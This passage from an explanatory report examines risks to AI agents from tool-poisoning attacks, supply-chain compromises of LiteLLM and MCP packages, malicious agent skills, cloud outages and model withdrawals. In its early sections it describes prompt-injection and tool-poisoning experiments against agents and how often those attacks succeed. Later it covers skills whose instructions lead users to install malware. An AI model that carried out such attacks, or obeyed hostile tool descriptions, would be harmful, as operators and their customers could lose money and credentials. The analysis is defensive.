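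The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more current. With misleading descriptions, GPT-5.4 resisted 22% of attacks and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 62%. Both developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

### One attempt and many

A success rate usually describes one attempt, but attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

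| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |

A model that resists 99% of attacks is likely to fail at least once against someone who can send it a hundred e-mails. An attacker could also send one e-mail to each of 10,000 shops. At a 1% success rate, about 100 of those attacks would succeed, and no shop would see more than one suspicious e-mail.

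Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that recognises a message as an attack will probably recognise it again. Repeating the same message therefore helps an attacker less than the table suggests. Changing the message between attempts makes repetition more useful.

ChainFuzzer's results show how much varying the input can matter. Wu and colleagues tested each of 100 confirmed flaws five times. The attacks succeeded in 18.2% of trials when they repeated the same input and 88.6% when they used five different versions. The comparison favours variation because the sample came from flaws that their program had found partly by varying the input. Without that step, the program had confirmed only 132 of the 365 flaws. Because the tested flaws were already known to work, the 88.6% rate also doesn't predict how often an attacker would succeed against an untested agent.

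The meaning of a resistance rate in an AI company's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, thus depends on how many attempts each attacker had and whether the attacker could change the attack after a failure. Small samples add to the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the very long description in all 40 runs, but that result would be consistent with an attack that succeeds up to about 7% of the time. At 7%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 52% of the time.

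### How realistic the attacks are

Most of these experiments begin after the attacker has gained a foothold. In MCPTox, the agent has already connected to the malicious server. In the WebMCP experiment, hostile code is already running on the page, where it could do a lot of damage even without an agent. The reported rates don't reflect how hard it is to get that far, though attackers have done so in real incidents.

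Attackers in the experiments also tend to know a lot about their targets. Wang and colleagues gave the model that helped write their attacks a complete list of each server's legitimate tools. This is realistic for a public server, whose tools anyone can look up, but less so for the retailer's private order database.

In other ways, the tests are too easy for the agents. MCPTox used general attack patterns rather than tuning them to a particular model or defence. A determined attacker could test many versions of an attack on a private copy of a popular agent and use only the one that worked best.

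The program around the model can also affect whether an attack succeeds. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 types of attack on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. Some weaknesses affected all three, but the success rate of attacks by hostile servers varied considerably with the product and the model. A success rate measured in a simple test program therefore may not hold for a commercial agent that uses the same model.

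A person who approves each call could stop some attacks, but the automated tests generally had no such person. Majeed and colleagues found that 63% of the real applications they studied also let the model run an enabled tool without asking for approval. Approval works best when the screen shows the full call. A manager could notice an unfamiliar account number on a refund, but probably not an exchange rate that is 1% too low.

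As with injected faults, the risk to working agents also depends on how often the problem arises. Suppose one retailer in 1,000 connects its agent to a certain malicious server, 63% of agents act without approval, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time, the only one of these figures that comes from the experiments. If approval always stops the attack, about 25 retailers in 100,000 would lose money the first time the attacker's rule applied.

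## Incident reports: compromised gateways, tools and skills

Reports of real attacks show how attackers gain the access that most of the experiments assumed they already had. The best documented case is LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that attackers compromised in March 2026 and again in October. It converts requests for more than 100 language models into one format, so that an agent can switch providers. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM was present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data. A gateway holds keys for several model providers and often runs next to databases and cloud accounts, so an attacker who can change its code may be able to steal the credentials for all of them at once.

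### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

The March attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each new version.

1. In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials. Trend Micro (2026) reports that Aqua did not replace them all at once, and that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.
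2. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to change 76 of the 77 release tags on Trivy's GitHub component. A release tag is a label that normally points to one version of the code. These tags now pointed to malware.
3. LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded the malicious Trivy. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it searched the memory of the machine running the pipeline and copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.
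4. On March 24, the attackers used that token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives three reasons why the Trivy scanner could cause so much damage. Every step of LiteLLM's pipeline ran in the same environment, that environment stored long-lived publishing credentials that any step could read, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version. A scanner needs to read code but not publish it, so separating the two jobs would have kept the credentials out of its reach.

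Pinning Trivy would have protected LiteLLM only if the pin had used a fingerprint of Trivy's files. Developers who had pinned Trivy's GitHub component to one of the altered tags still received the malware, because the tag kept its name.

Most LiteLLM users would have struggled to foresee this risk. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in building the package but did not include it in the finished version, so a list of the package's components would not normally mention it.

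### How a crash exposed the March malware

Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if no program was using LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and any secrets stored in the settings of running programs. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the malware installed a backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines.

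A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which read the startup file and launched the malware again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the package had crashed inside the coding agent Cursor. Openwall (2026), which published a security advisory the next day, also credits McMahon with the report.

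Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says they became available at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes later. Wiz says they were released at about 8:30 and blocked at 11:25, nearly three hours later. LiteLLM told users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00. If Wiz is right, a developer who installed the package at 9:00 could wrongly conclude that she was safe, so the version number is a better test than the installation time.

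### Who escaped in March

LiteLLM says the compromise did not affect customers who ran its official container image, which packages the program with the other software it needs. The image pinned its dependencies to exact versions and did not use the compromised PyPI packages. Developers who had installed version 1.82.6 or earlier and did not upgrade that day were also safe.

Users were at risk if they had installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version, or had installed another program that did so. LiteLLM's examples of such programs are agent frameworks and MCP servers. Suppose the retailer's order-database server used LiteLLM to summarise long customer histories. If the retailer rebuilt the server that morning, it could have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM or knowing that the server needed it.

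The attackers uploaded finished packages and did not change LiteLLM's public code on GitHub, so reading the source code would not have revealed the tampering. LiteLLM checked the previous 20 versions by comparing the published files with the corresponding source code and found no sign of tampering.

A developer can also avoid an attack by not using the dependency. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including one for connecting to models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM supports Mistral's models but sends requests directly to Mistral's service, so it had never installed the package. LiteLLM's developers have to maintain that connection themselves, which is work the package would have saved them.

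### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

On October 21, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. This time they did not need to steal a publishing token, because they took control of the release pipeline itself. LiteLLM (2026) published its corrected analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, two days later. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) sets out the sequence:

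1. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an experimental platform for running agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. The platform's agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code on GitHub. To do this, they used a token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's permissions.
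3. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the owner's token. This gave the attacker access to every LiteLLM repository.
4. The attacker then added automated jobs that copied secrets from the pipeline, and obtained the tokens of two engineers who could manage releases.
5. LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from an account tied to one particular device. Earlier that week, it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

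The second step involves an agent, though it did nothing wrong. The agent needed permission to propose changes, but LiteLLM gave it permission to do almost anything. A token limited to proposing changes in one repository would have been much less useful to the attacker.

Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes LiteLLM's reason for relaxing the approval rule, a "temporary push for more frequent releases". IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that two engineers needed to deliver bug fixes to customers every day. The original rule slowed this down because only the account tied to one office laptop could publish.

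Both of the year's attacks therefore began with credentials that their owners knew were exposed. Aqua had started to replace its tokens but left a gap, and LiteLLM had marked its master key for revocation but never revoked it.

### The first explanation and the corrected one

On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM gave a different account of how the tokens had leaked, described in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The company had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal copy of LiteLLM that anyone on the internet could reach. It had also seen Claude Code include users' GitHub tokens in responses, which LiteLLM could then save in its logs. The company believed the attacker had read the tokens in those logs, and suspected that a recently patched vulnerability had let the attacker in.

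This was a reasonable guess, because secrets can easily end up in a gateway's logs. In March, LiteLLM had disclosed that one of its features could write customers' API keys into logs that administrators and other staff could read. It had also fixed several flaws in the gateway during the spring, including one in the code that checks API keys.

LiteLLM later said that some of its early beliefs were inaccurate or incomplete, and it now treats the October 23 analysis as the definitive account. The correction changes what other companies should learn from the attack. The first account pointed to Claude Code and an unknown flaw in the gateway, but LiteLLM now attributes the attack to an exposed key that it had failed to revoke and a token with far too many permissions. Logs that contain tokens are still dangerous, even if they did not cause this attack.

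Many news reports appeared before the correction and repeat the first account, but some of their details don't depend on how the tokens leaked. For example, IT-Administrator reports that the attacker switched off a protection on LiteLLM's code and made the pipeline build from a lookalike repository belonging to "Berri-AI" instead of the real one belonging to "BerriAI". The security company Socket found the false name in the build records for LiteLLM's container image, which supports this part of the story.

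### What the October release did

The malicious version was available for different lengths of time in different places.

| Where users got it | Available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| Docker Hub, another container registry | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of the compromised package's publication, but the package stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half after that. It was downloaded about 49,000 times in total. If the downloads came at a steady rate, fewer than 3,000 had occurred when the first companies noticed the attack.

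The malware again ran whenever Python started. This made it awkward to remove, because pip, the program developers normally use to check and delete Python packages, itself runs on Python. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* explains that LiteLLM therefore told users to delete the malicious files by other means before running pip.

The malware looked for cloud and database credentials and for the login files of the AI coding products Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to read the table where LiteLLM stores its customers' keys for model providers. A second part of the malware regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of a server from which to download more code. The file was empty when Socket looked at it, but the attacker could have added an address later.

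Suppose the retailer runs its gateway from the container image labelled "latest", and the gateway restarts at noon UTC on October 21 with the new image, which contains the malware. TecnoAndroid reports that the attacker had left LiteLLM's code unchanged, so the gateway would probably keep forwarding requests and the agent would keep issuing refunds. Meanwhile, the malware copies the retailer's keys. Even if the retailer deletes the image the next day, the attacker can use the keys until the retailer revokes them.

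Customers who used the official container image were safe in the first attack, in March, but in the second the official image was malicious. A retailer that had fixed its installation to the exact image of an earlier version would have escaped both attacks. The label "latest" gave no such protection, and it made the damage harder to assess afterwards because, as Menow points out, a configuration file that specifies "latest" does not show which image the computer ran.

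### Why the repairs after March failed

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after the first attack, but it acknowledges in *What we are changing after October 21*, published on October 30, that this hardening did not prevent the second. Comparing the new safeguards with the steps of the October attack shows why.

| Safeguard | Attack it was meant to stop | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
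| Temporary publishing credentials | Theft of a long-lived publishing token | The real pipeline published the release, so the attacker needed no such token |
| Signed container images | An image that someone else uploads under LiteLLM's name | The real pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Pinned build tools | A poisoned update to a tool such as Trivy | The attacker entered with the owner's token |
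| Approval from one office laptop | A remote release with stolen tokens | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

The first three safeguards dealt with the route the attackers had used in March. The fourth was most likely to stop the October attack, though an attacker with an owner's permissions might have found a way to disable it too.

A signature shows which pipeline produced a file, but the pipeline signs whatever it builds. A customer who checked the signature on the malicious image would have found it valid. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the attack, and since November 15 it has signed releases without a stored key. That removes one secret an attacker could steal, but a hijacked pipeline could presumably still sign malware.

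LiteLLM first said that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent controls, but the corrected account suggests that the controls were not independent. Requiring two engineers to act protects a company if one of them is dishonest or loses a token. Here, the owner's token led the attacker to both engineers' tokens, so stealing that one token was enough. This was a common-cause failure among the people who approve software rather than the services that supply data.

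### Downloads and confirmed victims

The number of downloads is often the first figure reporters have, but it can be much higher or lower than the number of victims. An automated build system may download a package fifty times a day, while a company may share one copy among hundreds of machines.

The Vanguard USA reports 49,000 downloads for October, a figure Wiz took from public data on PyPI traffic. The Record reported that the attack was believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. If that estimate is based on the download count, it could be much too high.

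LiteLLM normally gets 92 million downloads a month, according to Tech Trenches. At that average rate, developers would have downloaded about 220,000 copies of all versions in the hour and 44 minutes that the malicious one was on PyPI, and its 49,000 downloads would be about 22% of the total. Traffic varies during the day, so the true share could be quite different. Most of the other downloads were probably for older, pinned versions.

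Estimates for the March attack are larger and harder to interpret. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service, Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK, another security company, counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations. It cautioned that appearing in its data does not prove that an organisation was compromised, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. For instance, a company's name could appear because a supplier had stored its address.

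CloudSEK also said that the attack might have exposed 434,000 pipelines for building and testing software. That is surprisingly high, because LiteLLM had about 95 million downloads in March, or about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes. Even over the nearly three hours that Wiz reported, the average would be about 385,000 downloads, and some of those would have been safe versions. One download can serve several pipelines, so the figure is possible, but it may include pipelines that could have installed the malware and didn't.

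The best evidence of harm is that someone used the stolen credentials. About four and a half hours after the October malware sent out its data, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen keys to Amazon's cloud and checking which AI models the keys could reach. This is the usual first step in "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account. In a small number of cases, the attacker also listed the victim's users and access keys. Wiz could see only the environments it monitored, so the number of victims it saw is a minimum.

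### Tools and skills that were malicious by design

LiteLLM is a legitimate project, so attackers had to break into its developers' systems. It is often easier to publish a malicious tool and wait for people to install it.

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let agents send e-mail through Postmark, a commercial e-mail service. Postmark had not published the server. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. The next one added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every e-mail to an address the server's author controlled. If the retailer's agent had used this server to confirm refunds, customers would have received their e-mails as usual, and the author would have received copies.

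The attack needed no prompt injection. The agent called the right tool with the right arguments, and the tool did what the user wanted along with something extra, so a record of the agent's calls would show nothing wrong. To detect the attack, the retailer would have had to inspect the outgoing messages or compare the new version's code with the old.

Koi Security noted that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that perhaps 300 organisations were using it. The estimate is based on a guess that one download in five led to active use, not on a count of victims.

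ClawHub, the skill registry that Li and colleagues later searched for honest mistakes, also hosted deliberate malware. In February 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on the registry and classified 341 as malicious, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. The skills looked useful, but their instructions told the user to install an extra program first. On Macs, that program was password-stealing malware.

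The 12% figure overstates how many attackers were active, since one campaign produced nearly all the malicious skills. It also doesn't measure how many people installed them. Someone can easily publish hundreds of near-identical skills, and many may never be installed.

The malicious step was in the skill's prose, where a scan of its code could miss it. Because the program was separate, the attacker also did not have to overcome the model's resistance to prompt injection, as long as a person followed the instructions.

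In August 2026, a campaign on skills.sh, another skill registry, combined features of the two earlier attacks. The skills were harmless at first and became malicious after they had gained users. A check on the day of publication would have passed them, and an operator who judged quality by the number of users would have trusted them more over time. Jia and colleagues found that most skills don't state a version, so it can be hard to tell whether a skill has changed since its last review.

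The attacks exploited different reasons for trusting a component.

| Incident | How the attacker got in | Why users trusted the component |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stole a publishing token | It was an established package on the official registry |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Took over the release pipeline | The same, and its container images carried LiteLLM's signature |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | Published the package | Fifteen versions had worked properly |
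| ClawHub, February 2026 | Published new skills | The descriptions looked useful |
| skills.sh, August 2026 | Used skills that already had users | The skills had been harmless before |

Only the ClawHub skills were malicious from the start. In the other four cases, an operator could have checked the component carefully, found nothing wrong and still been attacked through a later version. This fits the prediction that pinning protects against unwanted changes. It also complicates the advice to keep software up to date, because the people who installed new versions promptly were the ones at risk.

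### The dispute over MCP's local commands

People sometimes disagree about whether a component has a flaw. Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent, and the agent's application starts them by running a command from its configuration. Anthropic publishes a software kit that developers use to build this into their applications, and the kit runs whatever command it receives.

On April 15, 2026, the security company OX Security published an advisory describing this as a design flaw. An attacker who can change the configuration, for example through a web form that lets users add a server, can replace the command with one that steals files. Applications built with the kit inherit this behaviour, even if their developers haven't considered it. In the headline on *LiteLLM PyPI Malware Steals Cloud, Crypto, Slack, and Discord Keys*, OX Security claims that Anthropic's "design choice"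 exposed more than 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers to complete takeover.

Anthropic replied that the behaviour is expected. This part of the kit is meant to start a program, which requires running a command. On this view, the application's developer has to decide who may supply the command, as the developer of any other program would.

LiteLLM was one of the affected applications, and its response gives some support to both sides. Its gateway let users add MCP servers, and some of the endpoints for adding them passed the user's command to Anthropic's kit. In its security update, LiteLLM (2026) says that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to exploit the flaw. The company fixed the problem in its own code, which now also requires an administrator role to reach the command. So an application can protect itself without a change to Anthropic's kit. But LiteLLM had to discover the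 problem first, and every other application with the same weakness has to make its own repair.

OX's numbers don't settle the argument because they count downloads, and many copies of the software run on a developer's own computer with commands that the developer wrote. That developer can already run any command there and gains nothing from the flaw. The danger is greatest where strangers, or text that an agent has read, can influence the configuration. Anthropic is right that the kit can't determine where a command came from. But a safer default, such as a list of permitted programs, could protect applications whose developers never considered the question. It would make unusual servers harder to set up.

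### Which attacks become public

A bug in the malware exposed the first LiteLLM attack, while security companies' scans caught the second within minutes. Koi Security found the malicious e-mail server by watching for changes in packages, and found the ClawHub skills by searching the whole registry. All of these attacks involved public files that outsiders could download and inspect.

Outsiders can't examine the code of a private MCP server or of a router that alters one reply in a thousand. If postmark-mcp had run the same code on a remote server, users would have had no package to examine. Researchers found the hostile resellers in the router studies only by setting traps for them. Incident reports are therefore most informative about attacks on public packages and registries, which may or may not be the most common kind.

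The number of unreported attacks is also unknown, so any estimate of the total depends on the share assumed to become public. Five reported cases would suggest about ten attacks in total if that share is half, and about a hundred if it is one in twenty. The March attack on LiteLLM might have gone unnoticed for longer if the attackers had tested their malware more carefully.

Security companies, which have a commercial interest in the subject, wrote many of the reports. CloudSEK, for example, released its large estimate for March along with a free tool for checking exposure. The findings can still be true, and the technical details are often easy to check because several companies analysed the same malicious files. The estimates of how many organisations were harmed are much harder to verify, and they attract the most attention.

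Victims' own interests can affect what they report. LiteLLM has been unusually open about its mistakes, including its failure to revoke a key, but outsiders depend on its word for much of what happened inside its systems. According to the company's first account, the attacker deleted records of the release, which limited what investigators could see. A company that depended less on public trust might have said only that it had removed a malicious version and that users should upgrade.

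## Incident reports: outages, faulty data and withdrawn services

Agents can also lose a dependency without any attack. In late 2025, software faults at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and at the network company Cloudflare disrupted many online services for hours. In 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off a new model for 19 days, and OpenAI announced it would stop supplying models to a popular coding product. Some customers' backups worked, but others failed because they relied on the same faulty component as the main service.

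### How AWS deleted its own addresses

The AWS outage of October 20, 2025, began with DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automated software removed every address:

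1. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect from separate locations, so that one copy can fail without stopping the others.
2. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
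4. The slow Enactor then replaced the newer list with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
5. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up of old lists and deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address, and no Enactor could repair the record.

The three Enactors ran in separate places but edited the same record. The fault required two Enactors, so a backup meant to make the system safer helped cause the outage.

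DynamoDB's addresses disappeared at 06:48 UTC, and engineers restored them by 09:25. The wider disruption lasted until 21:20, about 14.5 hours in total, because other AWS services had fallen behind. The software that manages the virtual machines AWS rents out needs DynamoDB to renew a lease on each physical server, and many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that its attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers worked by trial and error, limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system.

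New virtual machines then started without working network connections because the network settings were also backlogged. Automatic health checks wrongly marked some equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers had to switch off this automatic failover to get healthy equipment back into service.

### Which AWS backups worked

| Backup | What happened |
|---|---|
| Copies of a customer's database in other regions | They kept working, but exchanged updates with Virginia late |
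| Automatic failover between groups of load balancers | It removed healthy equipment after false alarms |
| AWS's support centre in another region | It took over, but invalid account data locked customers out |
| Redshift, a data-analysis service, in other regions | Some users could not run queries because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia |

AWS had designed the support centre to bypass the account system if that system stopped responding properly. Instead, the account system returned invalid answers, and the support centre failed because it accepted them. This cause of failure also matters for agents, and it supports the prediction that backups help more with outages than with false data.

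The Redshift problem came from a transitive dependency that customers could hardly have known about. A company could have kept all its data in Europe and still needed a service in Virginia to read it.

Suppose the refund agent's payment company stores its records in DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. The payment tool starts returning errors at 2:48 p.m. Singapore time, even if the retailer doesn't use AWS itself. If the retailer's own gateway runs on a virtual machine in the same region, the gateway keeps working, because the outage did not affect machines that were already running. But if an engineer tries to fix the payment errors by replacing that machine, the new one may not start for hours.

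The fault spread beyond Amazon, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Agents that needed DynamoDB would have failed too, but the number is unknown. AWS's report covers cloud services in general and does not measure the effect on agents.

### The data file that stopped Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On November 18, 2025, a faulty data file stopped much of that traffic. The file lists the features that a machine-learning model uses to classify visitors as people or bots. A database query produces a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly sends it to all its machines because bots keep changing their tactics.

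Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change gave the query that generates the feature file access to a second set of tables, so the file listed features more than once. The software that handles customers' traffic normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, which crashed the software.

At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, went down at the same time. That turned out to be a coincidence, but it made an attack look more likely.

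Engineers stopped the faulty files at 14:24 and had sent out an older, working version by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

The fault arrived in the data, so pinning the traffic software to one version would not have prevented this outage. Going back to a stored copy of the data ended it. A bot-detection file is still useful after a few hours, which fits the prediction that stockpiles help as long as the stored item stays good. Using a stored exchange rate would be riskier because it goes out of date faster.

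### One faulty file, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and both versions read the faulty file. The new version returned error pages. The old version kept running without errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many real people.

If the retailer's refund form had used the old version and blocked visitors with low scores, customers could not have submitted it. The refund agent would have seen an empty queue, and its records would have looked the same as if no one had tried to request a refund.

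Some of Cloudflare's other services depended on the same software. At 13:05, engineers reduced errors in a storage service and a login service by sending those services' traffic through an older version of the software, where the fault did less damage. Customers also had trouble reaching the dashboard, because its login page used a Cloudflare service that had failed. Some may therefore have been unable to change their websites' Cloudflare settings.

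After the main fault was fixed, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard again from about 14:40 to 15:30. AWS's lease software had a similar problem. Both cases support the prediction that retries can overload a service, but the overload occurred at the provider that was recovering. Each report covers only its own company's systems, so neither shows whether competitors also slowed down.

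dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the services affected. That confirms an effect on AI products, but not on agents in particular. Agents could have lost many tools at once, since Sohail found most of a small sample of MCP servers on Cloudflare's network, but Cloudflare's report gives no figures for MCP servers.

### Claude Fable 5: withdrawn after three days

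Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US government directive to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The CADE Project points out that the directive itself did not order a general shutdown.

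The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, but officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about the models.

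The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* (2026) reports that customers who used the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer. An operator with accounts at both Anthropic and AWS lost access to Fable 5 through both when Anthropic withdrew the model.

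The model also came back with new safeguards and access changes, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). An agent that worked well on June 11 might therefore have behaved differently on July 1. Even operators who waited for the model to return would have needed to repeat at least some of their tests.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the harm. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few companies can have built much that depended on it. A similar order against a model that agents had used for a year could be much more disruptive, and would be a clear case of the "chokepoint effect" that Farrell and Newman describe.

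### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding product Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. SpaceX now owns Twitter and Musk's AI company, xAI. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

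OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, but said it would not supply new models during that time.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) also quotes his estimate that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. The threat to Cursor as a whole therefore looks small, but it extended to all the traffic of any developer who used only OpenAI's models.

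The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access on November 12, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new deadline. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has explained what those protections are, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI's original concern was resolved or outweighed by commercial interests.

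Companies had made similar decisions before. The newsletter post *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted the coding product Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, apparently because of reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access because OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major model launch. An operator that watches only its supplier's reliability would miss the risk of losing access because of how its staff use the service or, as with Cursor, because it has a new owner.

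### Why a new key was not enough

Cursor's users could have kept some access after the cutoff by entering their own OpenAI key. According to OpenAI's help page, this worked only for chat and agents running locally in the desktop application. It did not cover cloud agents, background agents, automations or Cursor's command-line program, so it was least useful for agents that work without a developer at the computer.

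Even a supported feature could fail with a new, valid key. *With custom model api key get request error*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a failure in Cursor's feature for customers' own API keys. The feature sent requests in an older format, but the user's chosen OpenAI model accepted only a newer one.

OpenAI told customers in June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and several other models on December 11. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) says that changing the model's name is enough for most programs. But a program that uses "minimal" reasoning needs a different setting, because the recommended replacements for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano do not offer it. GPT-6.1 Terra, which replaces GPT-5 mini, also requires the newer request format for tool calls. Customers who had trained their own version of a retiring model lose it on the same day.

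Prices can change too. Suppose each refund uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, both before and after the switch.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 100,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $700 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 / $5.00 | $2,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $250 |

Luna is cheaper than the old model, but the retailer would have to test whether it handles refunds well enough.

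A program that still calls a retired OpenAI model gets an error, so the failure is easy to notice. Google instead planned to start automatically sending requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models on December 1. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that the answers, speed and cost will change. The agent keeps working, but its operator may not notice that a different model is now making the decisions.

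### Moving the refund agent to another model

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, lists prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and workflows among the things that developers need to be able to move. For the refund agent, a move to another company's model would involve at least four jobs:

1. Engineers convert the four tool definitions to the new provider's format and check that the retailer's program can read the tool calls that come back.
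2. They revise the prompts. Instructions that work for the old model may not suit the new one, just as the models that Woo and colleagues tested differed in how they responded to the position of an error message.
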